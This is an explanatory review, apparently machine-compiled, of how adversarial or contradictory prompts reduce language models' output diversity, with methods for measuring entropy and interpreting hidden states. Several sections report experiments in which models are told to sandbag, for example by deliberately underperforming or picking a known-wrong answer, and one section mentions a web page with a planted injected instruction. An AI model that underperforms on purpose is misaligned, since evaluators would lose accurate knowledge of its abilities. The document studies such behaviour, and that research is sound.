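# Loss of output diversity in language models under adversarial or contradictory context, and its relation to internal representations

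## What does it mean for a model's outputs to collapse?

A large language model normally gives varied answers to different questions, and it usually gives several different answers to one open question asked many times. Under some prompts, that variety nearly disappears. "Behavioural entropy collapse" is a descriptive name for this loss, not a settled technical term. Behavioural entropy is the spread of a model's observable outputs, and it collapses when a prompt reduces it far below its level under a matched control prompt.

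*Instruction Complexity Induces Positional Collapse in Adversarial LLM Evaluation* (Cacioli, 2026) reports a clear case of collapse on a multiple-choice test. Cacioli gave Llama-3-8B, a small model from Meta, 2,000 exam questions with ten options each. The prompt told the model to work out the likeliest correct answer and then pick a different one. Any of nine letters would usually have satisfied this instruction, but the model answered I on 99.9% of the questions. Under an honest prompt, its most common letter made up 14.4% of its answers. When Cacioli removed the question and left only the formatting instruction, the model again answered I every time. So the content of the questions had almost stopped affecting the output. Cacioli did not measure whether the content still affected the model's internal computation.

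### From hidden states to answers

A model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It represents each token as a list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers. Every layer updates every list, drawing on the lists for earlier tokens through a mechanism called attention. The list for one token at one layer is called a hidden state. Llama-3-8B has 32 layers, and each of its hidden states contains 4,096 numbers.

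The next token depends directly on just one of these lists, the last layer's hidden state for the most recent token. The model multiplies that list by a fixed matrix to get one score for each token in its vocabulary, and a formula then turns the scores into probabilities. Geng, Mohamed and colleagues (2026), in *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models*, give it in the standard form:

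$$p(v) = \frac{\exp(z_v/\tau)}{\sum_u \exp(z_u/\tau)}$$

Here $z_v$ is the score of token $v$, the sum runs over the vocabulary, and $\tau$ is the temperature, which the user or provider sets. Suppose only three letters are possible, with scores of 2, 1 and 0. At temperature 1 their probabilities are about 67%, 24% and 9%. At temperature 0.5 the top letter rises to 87%, and at temperature 2 it drops to 51%. Token entropy measures how spread out the next-token probabilities are, and it is near zero when one token has almost all the probability.

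To produce text, the program can draw a token at random according to these probabilities (sampling) or always take the most probable one (greedy decoding). It then appends the token and repeats the process. Cacioli used greedy decoding, which in principle gives the same reply to the same prompt every time, so the collapse is a loss of variety across different questions rather than across repeated runs of the same question. Greedy decoding also hides how probable the chosen token was. For example, a model gives the answer "I" whether the probability of that letter is 51% or 99.9%.

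Outside researchers cannot always control this step. In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) gave 105 models prompts such as "Name a tree" through a commercial routing service, then repeated the prompts while requesting a temperature of 0. The spread of answers did not change for 47 of the models, including every Claude model and every GPT model from GPT-5 on, so the setting had no effect on them.

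### Adversarial and contradictory context

Adversarial context is prompt content meant to make the model fail. Contradictory context is prompt content that conflicts with itself, with another instruction or with what the model learned in training. A single prompt can meet both definitions, because the first concerns the purpose of the content and the second concerns logical conflict.

Adversarial context includes orders to fail, like Cacioli's, and injected instructions. For example, a user might ask for a summary of a web page in which someone has planted a line telling the model to print an advertisement instead. Sustained pressure is also adversarial, as when a user rejects a correct answer turn after turn without giving a reason.

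A false statement contradicts what the model learned, even if nobody meant harm by it. *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026) tested prompts in which an expert supposedly favours a wrong option. Accuracy was 30.0% with that cue and 49.9% with neutral filler in its place. Two instructions can also be impossible to satisfy together. In *Wait, that's not an option* (2024), models received simple problems with two wrong options and an order to respond only with A or B, so they could not answer correctly without breaking the order. The models behaved very differently when the order was removed.

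A prompt can make a model wrong without making it repetitive. If a false cue in a multiple-choice test points to B on one question and to D on the next, a model that follows every cue will get every question wrong. Its answers will still vary across the test, even if repeated samples of any one question all agree.

### Why the control prompt has to match

Some models always give the same answer, even without a hostile prompt. *A Study on Large Language Models' Limitations in Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (2024) found many small models that always chose A. When the researchers shuffled the options, 11 of 13 models kept choosing the same letter rather than the same content. Testing those models only with a hostile prompt could therefore lead someone to blame the prompt for a bias the models already had.

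Harmless formatting can narrow outputs as well. Chat models normally receive text inside a template, a set of special markers that show where the user's and assistant's turns begin. *The Price of Format* (Yun, An and colleagues, 2025) compared the full template with the bare instruction in five chat models on nine tasks, keeping each model's weights fixed. The bare instruction gave more varied outputs in 41 of the 45 comparisons. On one story-completion task, the average distance in meaning between Llama-3-8B's replies was 0.19 with the template and 0.38 without it. Sampling at a high temperature did not close the gap.

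Yun and colleagues then replaced the template's markers with meaningless ones, which increased diversity only modestly. Even the plain words "user" and "assistant" kept diversity below the level of the bare instruction. Token entropy early in the reply was also lower with the template. They argue that training on templated conversations turns the markers into a cue for a narrow range of replies. This is consistent with the results, although they measured outputs and not hidden states. However, on tasks that depend on structure, such as grade-school maths and precise instruction-following, models did worse with the bare prompt than with the format used in training.

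Asking for replies in a data format can make different models' answers more alike. Parikh (2026), in *Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models*, asked models to "pick a word", first in plain chat and then with the reply in JSON, a format that software uses to exchange data. The most common word, "serendipity", rose from 41% of all answers to 64%, and the number of distinct words fell from 52 to 36. Across the whole set of prompts, however, the variety within each model's own answers barely changed, and the loss of diversity came mostly from different models choosing the same word. Pooled figures like these therefore cannot establish behavioural entropy collapse in any single model. They do show that format can affect the results, so an experimenter who compares a hostile prompt in JSON with a polite one in plain chat cannot tell whether tone or format caused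 a difference.

### Losses of diversity that happen in training

In all the cases so far, only the prompt changes, and the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) stay fixed. Three other effects with similar names come from changes to the weights.

Developers first train a base model to predict large amounts of text, then post-train it to be a useful assistant. The usual stages of post-training are supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example replies; direct preference optimisation (DPO), in which it learns from pairs of better and worse replies; and reinforcement learning (RL), in which it is rewarded for good replies. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) tracks the loss of diversity through 13 versions of Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published a copy after every stage. Karouzos and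 colleagues sampled 16 replies per prompt on 15 tasks and measured how much the replies differed in meaning.

| Version of Olmo 3 | Change at SFT | Change at DPO | Change at RL | Base diversity retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62% | −4% | +4% | 38% |
| Instruct | −38% | −23% | −5% | 34% |
| RL-Zero (RL only) | none | none | −7% | 93% |

The Think version learned from worked solutions written by two other models, and it lost most of its diversity at once. Instruct learned from more sources and lost its diversity more gradually, but ended at nearly the same level. The comparison is imperfect because Instruct's fine-tuning started from the Think model, which had already lost diversity, so Instruct's 38% loss is a steep fall followed by a partial recovery.

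On a creative-writing task, the Think model used a far more varied vocabulary than the base model, but its stories were more alike in meaning. Some of the loss of diversity was harmless because the missing outputs were mistakes. When Karouzos and colleagues counted only correct answers, less than a tenth of the drop in diversity remained on one coding test, but 83% remained on an instruction-following test. RL-Zero kept its diversity but solved only 50% to 61% of grade-school maths problems, compared with 93% for Think.

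Karouzos and colleagues also suppressed the Think models' written reasoning and found that diversity did not return. They conclude that changes at inference time alone cannot fix the problem. This conclusion seems too strong, because Yun and colleagues removed the chat markers instead and recovered much of the diversity, though in different models.

The main lesson for research on prompts is that models start with very different levels of diversity. The average distance between replies was 0.32 in the base model and 0.12 in the finished Think model. If a hostile prompt lowered both by 0.10, it would remove about a third of the base model's spread and more than four fifths of Think's. Parikh's census used a cruder test and found a similar pattern. The entropy of one-word answers from Olmo 3 7B fell from 3.04 bits in the base model to 1.87 after supervised fine-tuning, and then to 1.49 and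 1.43. Part of the first drop comes from the model learning to answer the question. Even base models start low, since Wu and Farnia (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?*, found that the outputs of three open model families vary less than the text the models learned from. Training methods designed to preserve diversity may not restore it. *Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse* found that stories still converged on similar emotional arcs and openings under such methods.

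Policy entropy collapse is a narrowing of a model's choices during reinforcement learning. A policy is a rule for choosing the next action in a given situation. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) applies this to language models by treating the prompt and the tokens so far as the situation and the next token as the action. Policy entropy is therefore token entropy averaged over many positions. Rewards raise the probability of whatever succeeded and leave less for the alternatives, so the model tries fewer of them. In one training run in *What Broke & Why* (2026), a search agent's entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 steps.

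This fall in entropy is avoidable. Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, added an entropy bonus that switched on only when entropy fell below its starting level. Entropy then stayed near that level, and the model did better on a competition maths exam than one trained without the bonus. However, falling entropy is not always a fault. *Long-MDR* (2026) counts a sustained fall as collapse only if the reward has also stopped rising, since a model that is getting better at a task should become more certain. Similarly, a model that gives the same answer to an easy question every time has low entropy but is working properly.

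Model collapse happens over generations of models, each trained on text that earlier ones produced. Rare content disappears first because, as *ForTIFAI* (2025) explains, a model learns from a finite sample and so misses some rare content, and the usual ways of generating text favour likely sequences. The next model then sees even less of it. According to *Technohybridism* (2026), Gerstgrasser and colleagues reported in 2024 that collapse does not follow when generated text accumulates alongside human text instead of replacing it.

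A model can produce outputs that look like collapse even when its weights are fixed. Geng and colleagues had models rephrase a sentence, then rephrase the result, for 50 rounds. Under greedy decoding, Qwen2.5-7B alternated between "We begin with a prologue" and "We start with a prologue". With sampling, the chains produced many more distinct sentences. Since no weights changed, the repetition came from the loop and the decoding rule.

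### Four possible outcomes

Llama-3-8B's long run of I's has at least two possible explanations. The instruction may have disrupted the hidden states so badly that no usable trace of the correct answer formed, in which case outputs and internal structure would have changed together. Or the hidden states may have carried the correct answer just as they do under an honest prompt, and the narrowing happened as the model converted them into final scores. The outputs would then have changed without any change in the stored answer. Cacioli raises explanations of both kinds and says that the experiment cannot distinguish between them.

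The remaining possibilities arise when the diversity of the outputs does not change. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (Cacioli, 2026) reports that Qwen-2.5-7B's spread of answer letters was almost the same when it was told to underperform (0.974 on a scale from 0 to 1) as under honest instructions (0.969). The letters alone cannot show whether the instruction to underperform changed nothing inside the model or changed its hidden states in some way that did not affect the answers.

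Experiments without hostile prompts suggest that the link between a model's internal activity and the entropy of its output depends heavily on what one measures. *Representational Curvature Modulates Behavioral Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that, in two older models, token entropy tends to be higher where the path of middle-layer hidden states from token to token bends more sharply. *Entropy and Attention Dynamics in Small Language Models* (2026) reports that attention spread out over the course of the reply in all four models, while output entropy rose in two of them and fell in the other two.

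Correlations like these don't show whether the internal property affects the output. Steering tests this directly by adding a chosen vector to the hidden states while the model generates text. In *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026), steering along an internal representation of the model's own entropy barely changed its output entropy, but steering along a representation of surprise did change it. Researchers who report that a model's internals did or did not change therefore need to say which measure they used. Under the same hostile prompt, the overall shape of the hidden states could change a great deal while the correct answer remained readable in them.

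## How is the diversity of outputs measured?

Most measures of output diversity build on Shannon entropy. If a model gives answer $i$ with probability $p_i$, the entropy of its answers is

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

Entropy is zero when one answer has all the probability. Its maximum is $\ln K$, reached when all $K$ possible answers are equally likely. Entropy is measured in nats with natural logarithms and in bits with base-2 logarithms, and one nat is about 1.44 bits.

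Raw entropy, $H$, is hard to interpret, so researchers often convert it. Normalised entropy, $H/\ln K$ for $K$ possible answers, runs from 0 to 1. The effective number of outcomes, $\exp(H)$, is the number of equally likely answers that would have the same entropy.

Entropy depends on how the less common answers are distributed, as well as on the share of the most common one. Suppose a model taking a ten-option test picks one letter 90% of the time and spreads the other 10% evenly over the remaining nine. The most common letter contributes 0.09 nats to the entropy, and the others together contribute 0.45. The total is about 0.54 nats, or 0.24 when normalised, which corresponds to 1.7 effective options. If the other 10% all went to a single letter, the entropy would be only 0.33 nats, or 1.4 effective options.

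Cacioli reported a normalised entropy of 0.971 for Llama-3-8B under the honest prompt, which corresponds to 9.4 effective letters. When the prompt told the model to find the right answer and avoid it, the value was 0.006, or 1.01 effective letters. Entropy doesn't depend on which answer is most common, so it would stay at zero if a prompt moved every answer from C to I.

### Variety within one prompt and across many

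Entropy can measure the spread of many answers to one prompt or of single answers to many prompts. The two values can be very different for the same model. The table gives both, in nats, for three imaginary models on a multiple-choice test with ten options per question, where each letter is correct equally often.

| Model | Entropy within one prompt | Entropy across all questions | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
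| Always correct | 0 | 2.30 | 2.30 |
| Guesses at random | 2.30 | 2.30 | 0 |
| Always answers I | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A model that is always correct gives the same answer each time a question is repeated, but its answers vary as much as possible across questions. Measuring only the variety of repeated answers to one question would not distinguish it from the model that always answers "I".

The last column has a standard name, mutual information. Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *RAGEN-2*, write the relation as

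$$H(Z) = I(X;Z) + H(Z \mid X)$$

Here $X$ is the prompt and $Z$ is the output. $H(Z \mid X)$ is the average entropy of the outputs for a given prompt, $H(Z)$ is the entropy of the outputs pooled across all prompts, and $I(X;Z)$ is how much information an output gives about its prompt.

Wang and colleagues trained AI agents with reinforcement learning and found that an agent's written reasoning could stay varied for each prompt while becoming interchangeable between prompts. They called this template collapse. To detect it, they calculated how probable each piece of reasoning was under every prompt in a batch, then checked whether the prompt that produced it gave the highest probability. If reasoning is interchangeable across a batch of 64 prompts, the check succeeds 1 time in 64. One of their estimates of mutual information had a correlation of +0.39 with final task performance, while the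 correlations for entropy were slightly negative. The weights changed during these experiments, but the same calculation would work for a fixed model under different prompts.

Next-token probabilities allow the same comparison. In *Measuring and Analyzing Intelligence via Contextual Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, Shim (2025) gave Llama 3.3 70B a thousand overlapping 600-token passages from *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*. The average entropy of the next token was 0.12 bits (1.1 effective tokens), while the entropy of the averaged distribution was 7.7 bits (about 210 effective tokens). Shim divides the first entropy by the second to get an uncertainty index, calls its fall almost to zero "entropy collapse", and suspects that the model had memorised the book. The model's predictions still changed with the text, so this is not behavioural entropy collapse.

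A model can have high entropy across questions without using the questions. When Cacioli put a nonsense question above real answer options, normalised entropy stayed above 0.9. Cacioli therefore also tested whether a model under hostile instructions still did worse on the questions it had missed under the honest prompt. For each model, the two tests agreed in only three of the six hostile conditions. In most of the other conditions, the model favoured a few letters but its accuracy still depended on the question.

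### Entropy of the next token

Token entropy takes little compute when a developer makes the probabilities available, because the model produces the whole distribution in one pass, without repeated sampling. But it describes only one position, and the choice of token there may have little to do with the answer.

Vera (2026), in *Intention Collapse*, measured entropy over the whole vocabulary at the first token of the reply, and warns that this does not measure uncertainty about the answer options. For example, a model might start with "The" 50% of the time, "Answer" 40% of the time and "B" 10% of the time. Its token entropy would be 0.94 nats even if it always settled on B. For multiple-choice tests, Vera suggests keeping only the option letters and rescaling their probabilities to add up to 1. In this example, only B would remain, so the entropy would be zero. Vera had not stored the individual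 probabilities, so could report only the full-vocabulary version.

Averaging over a long reply creates a similar problem. Papamichalis and Ruane (2026), in *What Does Chain-of-Thought Entropy Measure?*, divide the vocabulary into "scaffold" tokens, such as "wait", "thus" and formatting marks, and everything else, which they call content. If $s$ is the probability that the next token is scaffold, token entropy splits exactly into three parts:

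$$H = H_b(s) + s\,H_{\text{scaffold}} + (1-s)\,H_{\text{content}}$$

The term $H_b(s)$ is the uncertainty about whether a scaffold token comes next, and the other terms are the uncertainty about which scaffold or content token it would be. Papamichalis and Ruane found that, in models trained heavily on mathematics or on another model's reasoning, scaffold choices accounted for 26% to 41% of the fifth of positions with the highest entropy. In the older GPT-2 and Pythia models, the figure was at most 3%. A prompt that made a modern model stop writing "wait" could therefore lower its average token entropy without making its answers less varied. But it isn't safe to ignore the scaffold entirely, because in one reasoning model the choice of connective carried information about the content token that followed.

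*Can Small Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Mudgal, 2026) reports that low token entropy can also coexist with disagreement between samples. Mudgal tested small models on five benchmarks, and average token entropy was near zero in 32 of 35 model-benchmark pairs, whether the answers were right or wrong. In one example, a model answered D with a token entropy of 0.000 bits, but five samples gave D, A, B, D and C, an answer entropy of 1.92 bits. These two numbers probably describe different distributions, because if D really had almost all the probability, five samples would almost certainly all be D. Token entropy and answer entropy are comparable only if they come from the same prompt and decoding settings.

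### Entropy of meanings

In free text, a model can express one answer in many ways. "Paris" and "It's Paris" are different strings, but they are the same answer to a question about the capital of France. Semantic entropy removes this kind of variation. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, used it to flag likely errors, and they computed it in three steps:

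1. They sampled ten answers to each question at temperature 1.
2. A language model judged whether pairs of answers implied each other, given the question. Answers that implied each other went into the same group.
3. They added up the probabilities of the answers in each group, rescaled the totals to add up to 1, and computed the entropy over the groups.

When a provider hides the probabilities, the share of samples in each group can replace them. Farquhar and colleagues found that this discrete version worked about as well.

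Suppose ten answers all have different wording, but seven mean Paris and three mean Lyon. The entropy of the strings is 2.30 nats, the maximum for ten samples. The discrete semantic entropy is 0.61 nats, or 1.8 effective meanings.

The grouping step can go wrong. In one case, some answers gave the launch date of a television service as 1998 and others as 1 October 1998, so the method put them in separate groups and treated the model as uncertain. Long passages are harder to group because two biographies can agree on some facts and differ on others, so Farquhar and colleagues broke each biography into single claims and tested them one at a time.

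In the version that uses probabilities, long answers have very small probabilities because an answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. Farquhar and colleagues corrected for length by averaging the log-probability per token, although they acknowledge that this has little theoretical justification. Neither version measures differences in style. Both measure the variety of answers to a single prompt, so a model that gives the same wrong answer every time has a semantic entropy of zero.

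### Comparing the texts themselves

Prefix entropy is the entropy of the first few tokens of a reply, with each distinct opening counted as a separate outcome. It requires very little generated text, but it counts "I think" and "I believe" as different openings and misses any variety that appears later in the reply.

Distinct-n is the share of n-word sequences in a set of outputs that are unique. "The cat sat" and "the cat ran" contain four two-word sequences, three of them different, so distinct-2 is 0.75. Longer outputs tend to get lower scores because common sequences recur. *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration* (2025) also uses an adjusted version, which divides the number of different sequences by the number that random drawing would produce:

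$$V\left(1-\left(\frac{V-1}{V}\right)^{G}\right)$$

Here $G$ is the total number of sequences and $V$ is the number of possible ones. The adjustment is tiny for short outputs. If 1,000 single words were drawn at random from a vocabulary of 50,000, about 990 would be different, so the adjusted score is almost the same as the original. Comparing outputs of equal length is safer, but even then distinct-n measures only wording. The Olmo 3 Think model's stories had a richer vocabulary but more similar meanings than the base model's, so they could score as more diverse on this measure.

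The Vendi score compares meanings without sorting them into groups. A separate model turns each reply into a list of numbers called an embedding, and the researcher calculates the similarity of every pair of embeddings. For $n$ replies, these similarities form an $n \times n$ matrix $K$. *The Vendi Score* (2022) defines the score as the exponential of the entropy of the eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ of $K/n$, which add up to 1:

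$$\text{Vendi} = \exp\left(-\sum_i \lambda_i \ln \lambda_i\right)$$

If two replies have a similarity of 0.8, the eigenvalues are 0.9 and 0.1, and the score is 1.4. The score would be 1 for identical replies and 2 for completely dissimilar ones. In general, a score of $v$ means that the set is as diverse as $v$ completely dissimilar samples (*Applications of the Vendi score in genomic epidemiology*, 2025).

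The score depends on the embedding model, so *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) compares systems only when they are scored with the same embedding model. It also calculates the score for each prompt before averaging, so that differences between prompts don't count as diversity among the outputs for a single prompt.

In *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026) tested 21 measures of this general kind. They built sets of 10,000 sentences from Wikipedia and varied the number of topics, how evenly the sentences covered them, and how unrelated the topics were. They checked whether each measure ranked the sets in the right order. No measure met their standard on all three properties. Graph entropy did best, with an average rank correlation of 0.88, and the Vendi score reached 0.77.

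Su et al. advise against the most popular measure, the average distance between pairs of texts. Yun et al. and Karouzos et al. both reported average distances, so their exact percentages should be read with some caution. But results from a test on 10,000 sentences may not apply well to sets of 16 replies, and the ranking of the measures changed somewhat with the embedding model.

### Why small samples make entropy too low

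A model that chooses evenly among ten letters has an entropy of 2.30 nats. Ten samples will usually miss some letters and repeat others, so the entropy calculated from them averages only 1.77 nats. With five samples, the average is 1.35. For large samples, the shortfall is roughly $(K-1)/(2n)$ nats, where $K$ is the number of possible answers and $n$ is the number of samples. With 2,000 questions, as in Cacioli's experiment, the shortfall is about 0.002 nats, which is negligible.

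Semantic entropy has the same bias, and researchers often calculate it from only ten samples. In *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025) tested five models and found that the usual estimate was, on average, lower than a reference value from 100 samples. Their correction adapts a method from ecology, where researchers use the number of species seen only once to estimate how many a survey missed. If $k$ meanings appear in $n$ samples and $f_1$ of those meanings appear once, the estimated total is $kn/(n-f_1)$. For example, if ten samples contain five meanings and three of those meanings appear once, the estimated total is about seven. This formula fails when every sample has a different meaning, so McCabe and colleagues combined it with an estimate based on how strongly the answers imply one another. On biomedical questions,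 the combined method cut the mean squared error for Google's Gemma-2-9B from 1.64 to 0.78.

Using the same number of samples for both prompts does not remove the bias. Suppose the control prompt gives an even spread over ten letters and the hostile prompt puts 90% on one letter, as in the earlier example. The true fall in entropy is 1.76 nats, or 76%. With ten samples per prompt, the estimated fall would average 1.46 nats, or 82%, which is too small in absolute terms but too large as a percentage.

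The bootstrap, a common way to calculate error bars, lowers measured diversity because it samples the outputs with replacement, which creates duplicates. *One Tool, One Taste?* (2026) avoided this problem in a study of 73 website designs by drawing smaller subsets without replacement.

### A fall in entropy with repeated filler

Experiments on long prompts need filler text, and the choice of filler can affect the result. Tanner (2026), in *Measuring What Persists*, studied Ada, a persona that a 4,200-token document gives to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet. Tanner asked Ada for a status update on its research 50 times at temperature 1 and calculated the entropy of the first ten tokens (prefix entropy). With about 4,000 tokens of context, the responses had 20 different openings and a prefix entropy of about 2.5 nats. Tanner then lengthened the context by repeating one passage of neutral bureaucratic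 text. At 280,000 tokens, prefix entropy had fallen 54%, to 1.175 nats, which is equivalent to going from about 12 equally likely openings to about 3. Entropy rose on two other questions.

Tanner later tested varied filler using a different measure, "response geometry", which is the set of distances between the openings that different questions produce. The distance between two questions is 0 if their openings have the same distribution and about 0.83 if they have no openings in common. At about 143,000 tokens, repeated filler had lowered two of the three distances from 0.83 to about 0.80. With varied filler, the distances did not measurably change through 150,000 tokens. Tanner concluded that repetition, not length, had caused the earlier change.

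This conclusion is reasonable for the geometry, but it does not establish what caused the fall in entropy, because Tanner did not repeat the entropy measurement with varied filler and the new test stopped well short of 280,000 tokens. The geometry also cannot substitute for an entropy measurement, because openings can lose all their variety without changing it. Without the persona document, Claude gave the same opening to the status question in all 200 samples, yet the distances between questions were still at their maximum.

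### Controls for a claim of collapse

A hostile prompt and its control should have the same length, because token entropy falls as text gets longer, even when nothing in it is hostile. In Shim's test on *Alice*, Llama 3.3's average token entropy was 11.6 bits after three tokens, 1.4 after 30 and 0.17 after 90. The outputs should also have the same length. *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (2026) compared early and late text from simulations by cutting both into 16-token blocks and scoring ten blocks at a time. The normalised Vendi score fell from 0.716 to 0.696, a small drop that differences in length cannot explain.

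The prompts should also contain the same amount of repetition. If a user makes the same accusation in every turn, the control conversation should repeat a neutral sentence equally often.

Decoding settings need to stay the same across conditions, because a drop in temperature could look like collapse. In the earlier example of three letters with scores of 2, 1 and 0, token entropy is 0.44 nats at temperature 0.5, 0.83 at temperature 1 and 1.02 at temperature 2. Parikh found that some providers ignore the requested temperature, so researchers should check that the setting works.

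A prompt with no content shows what the model answers by default, but one such prompt may not be enough. When Cacioli asked for a random letter without a question, both Llama models always answered E, but they answered I when given only the formatting instruction.

Researchers should count refusals and unreadable replies separately. Cacioli counted unreadable replies and found at most 3 in 2,000. Researchers should also check whether the model followed the hostile instruction. In *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026), Qwen and Phi models largely ignored an order to underperform, so their varied answers are little evidence of how obeying such an order affects diversity.

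How researchers count refusals can decide the result. Suppose a model refuses 80% of the questions and spreads its other answers evenly over ten letters. Counting refusal as an eleventh answer gives 2.6 effective outcomes, which looks like a collapse, but dropping the refusals gives 10 and suggests no change. Dropping them also shrinks the sample, which lowers the estimated entropy. Researchers should therefore report the refusal rate, the entropy of the remaining answers and the number of those answers.

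## Do hostile instructions make answers less varied?

Some hostile instructions make answers less varied, but the effect depends heavily on the wording. A model told to fail a ten-option test could spread its answers over the nine wrong letters. It could also give the same letter every time, which would get about 90% of the questions wrong without reading any of them.

In the experiment that produced Llama-3-8B's long run of I's, Cacioli tested six ways of telling a model to do badly on Llama-3-8B and its successor, Llama-3.1-8B. The models answered questions on physics, law, psychology and economics with a single letter and no reasoning. Cacioli registered the hypotheses and analysis plan before collecting any data. The table lists the instructions from least to most specific, with the normalised entropy of the answer letters and, in brackets, the share of the most common letter.

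| Instruction | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Answer honestly | 0.971 (14%) | 0.983 (15%) |
| Vague hostile instruction | 0.922 (23%) | 0.921 (25%) |
| Deliberately underperform | 0.696 (50%) | 0.597 (64%) |
| Imitate a weaker model | 0.530 (53%) | 0.502 (72%) |
| Give a wrong answer | 0.859 (33%) | 0.836 (29%) |
| Find the likeliest answer, then avoid it | 0.006 (99.9%) | 0.202 (87%) |
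| Pick the least likely answer | 0.803 (36%) | 0.621 (57%) |

All six instructions reduced entropy, but by very different amounts. Llama-3-8B had 9.4 effective letters under the honest prompt, 8.4 under the vague instruction, 5.0 when told to underperform, and 3.4 when told to imitate a weaker model. Entropy was higher again when the model was told only to answer wrongly, so it did not change steadily as the instructions became more specific.

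The last two instructions both require some idea of which answer is right, but only one caused a near-total collapse. That instruction has two steps, because the model must find the most likely answer and keep track of it while choosing another. Picking the least likely option takes only one step. The extra step may have caused the collapse, but no other instruction in the experiment had two steps, so something else about its wording could be responsible.

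### Answers that crowd together but still depend on the question

To check whether the models were still using the questions, Cacioli calculated the correlation between a question's difficulty and whether the model got it right under the hostile instruction. A question counted as difficult if the model missed it under the honest prompt. A strongly negative correlation means the content still matters, and a correlation near zero suggests it does not.

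The correlations are easier to interpret as accuracy rates. The last two columns below give approximate rates, calculated from the published correlations and overall accuracy.

| Instruction | Correlation, Llama-3-8B | Correlation, Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3-8B's accuracy on questions it got right honestly | Its accuracy on the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vague hostile instruction | −0.569 | −0.579 | 63% | 9% |
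| Deliberately underperform | −0.371 | −0.363 | 41% | 10% |
| Imitate a weaker model | −0.180 | −0.289 | 22% | 9% |
| Give a wrong answer | −0.116 | −0.273 | 19% | 10% |
| Find the likeliest answer, then avoid it | +0.069 | −0.007 | 7% | 12% |
| Pick the least likely answer | −0.168 | −0.219 | 25% | 12% |

When told to underperform, Llama-3-8B answered half the questions with the same letter. Its answers were less varied but still related to the content, since it was about four times as likely to be right on a question it had previously answered correctly as on one it had missed.

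Cacioli counted answers as collapsed if normalised entropy was below 0.90 and one letter made up more than 40% of them, and as content-blind if the correlation was within 0.05 of zero. The two labels agreed only half the time, and in most of those cases neither applied. Both applied only to Llama-3.1-8B under the two-step instruction.

Under the two-step instruction, Llama-3-8B chose option I almost every time, but its correlation of +0.069 narrowly missed the cut-off for content-blindness. The position of the correct answers probably explains this. Under the honest prompt, the model did worse when the correct answer came later in the list, so questions with I as the answer were somewhat harder for it. A model that always chooses I gets only those questions right, which is enough to produce a small positive correlation even if the model's answers don't depend on the question.

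The correlation can also be weak when a model obeys well. Suppose a model knows the answers to 40% of the questions and avoids all of them, but guesses on the rest and gets 10% of those right. It is using the content as fully as it can, yet its correlation would be only about −0.21. A model that avoids some of the answers it knows and gives others could end up near zero. So a negative correlation is good evidence that content still matters, but a value near zero needs support from another measure. For the two-step instruction, the run of I's provides that support.

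### Do the letters follow the content?

Llama-3-8B's overall preference for E did not come from the content of the options. To test whether the wrong answers at E and F were just the most tempting ones, Cacioli's experiment on option order rotated each question's options by a random number of places, so that every option received a new letter. When told to underperform, the model chose E for 51.2% of the questions before the rotation and 49.9% after it.

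Individual answers were much less stable. After the rotation, the model gave the same letter as before on 37.3% of the questions and chose the same answer under its new letter on 19.7%. It did neither on the remaining 43.0%. Under the plan, confirming that the model was choosing by letter required the same letter on more than half the questions, so the formal result was ambiguous.

Accuracy at each letter helps explain this mixture. After the rotation, the model chose E on half of all questions but on 72.1% of those where E was correct. When A was correct, it chose A only 4.3% of the time. The letter strongly influenced the model's choice, but the content still affected it. The order to fail even made the model more accurate on questions where E was correct, since its overall accuracy under the honest prompt was 38.0%.

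Cacioli also reran the test with the order to underperform, this time drawing five samples per question at temperature 0.7. On average, the most common answer to a question made up only 47% of its samples. E and F were still the most common letters overall, so greedy decoding did not create the preference for them. Cacioli did not rerun the two-step instruction this way, and sampling might have produced less extreme results there.

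The size of the effect varied between experiments. Llama-3-8B's normalised entropy under the order to underperform was 0.793 in the pilot study (*Below-Chance Blindness*), 0.681 in the rotation experiment and 0.696 in the comparison of six instructions. All three used the same model and questions, so small differences between conditions are weak evidence of an effect. This variation is far too small to explain the fall to 0.006.

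### Why the letter I?

Both Llama models also answered I when given only the formatting instruction, so Cacioli suggests that the two-step instruction made them fall back on a default. This is plausible, but the match is weaker evidence than it appears. Greedy decoding always gives the same letter for an unchanged prompt, so only the choice of I is informative. The request for a random letter produced E, so a collapse could have matched at least two "defaults". The two models are closely related, so their agreement adds little.

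Four explanations remain possible:

- The models may have failed to break the instruction into two steps.
- They may have understood both steps but lost track of the correct answer before using it.
- The wording may have triggered a preference for the token "I" that has nothing to do with the questions.
- The collapse may be a side effect of compression, because Cacioli ran versions of the models with less precise weights to fit them on a consumer graphics card.

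The match with the formatting prompt does not rule out compression, since the same compressed models answered both prompts. Some indirect evidence counts against the idea that models lose the correct answer. In *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms*, Tan, Le and Williams-King (2026) used prompts or further training to make three models, including Llama-3-8B, answer science questions badly. They could usually restore most of the lost accuracy by editing the hidden states at one layer. However, their prompt told the models to answer badly, which is closer to the instructions under which answers still depended somewhat on content than to the two-step instruction.

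Some of these explanations are easy to test. If the models prefer the token "I", replacing the letters with neutral symbols should change the result. Running the full-precision models would test whether compression affects the result. Letting the models write down the most likely answer before choosing another would show whether they can do the steps separately.

### Other small models and larger ones

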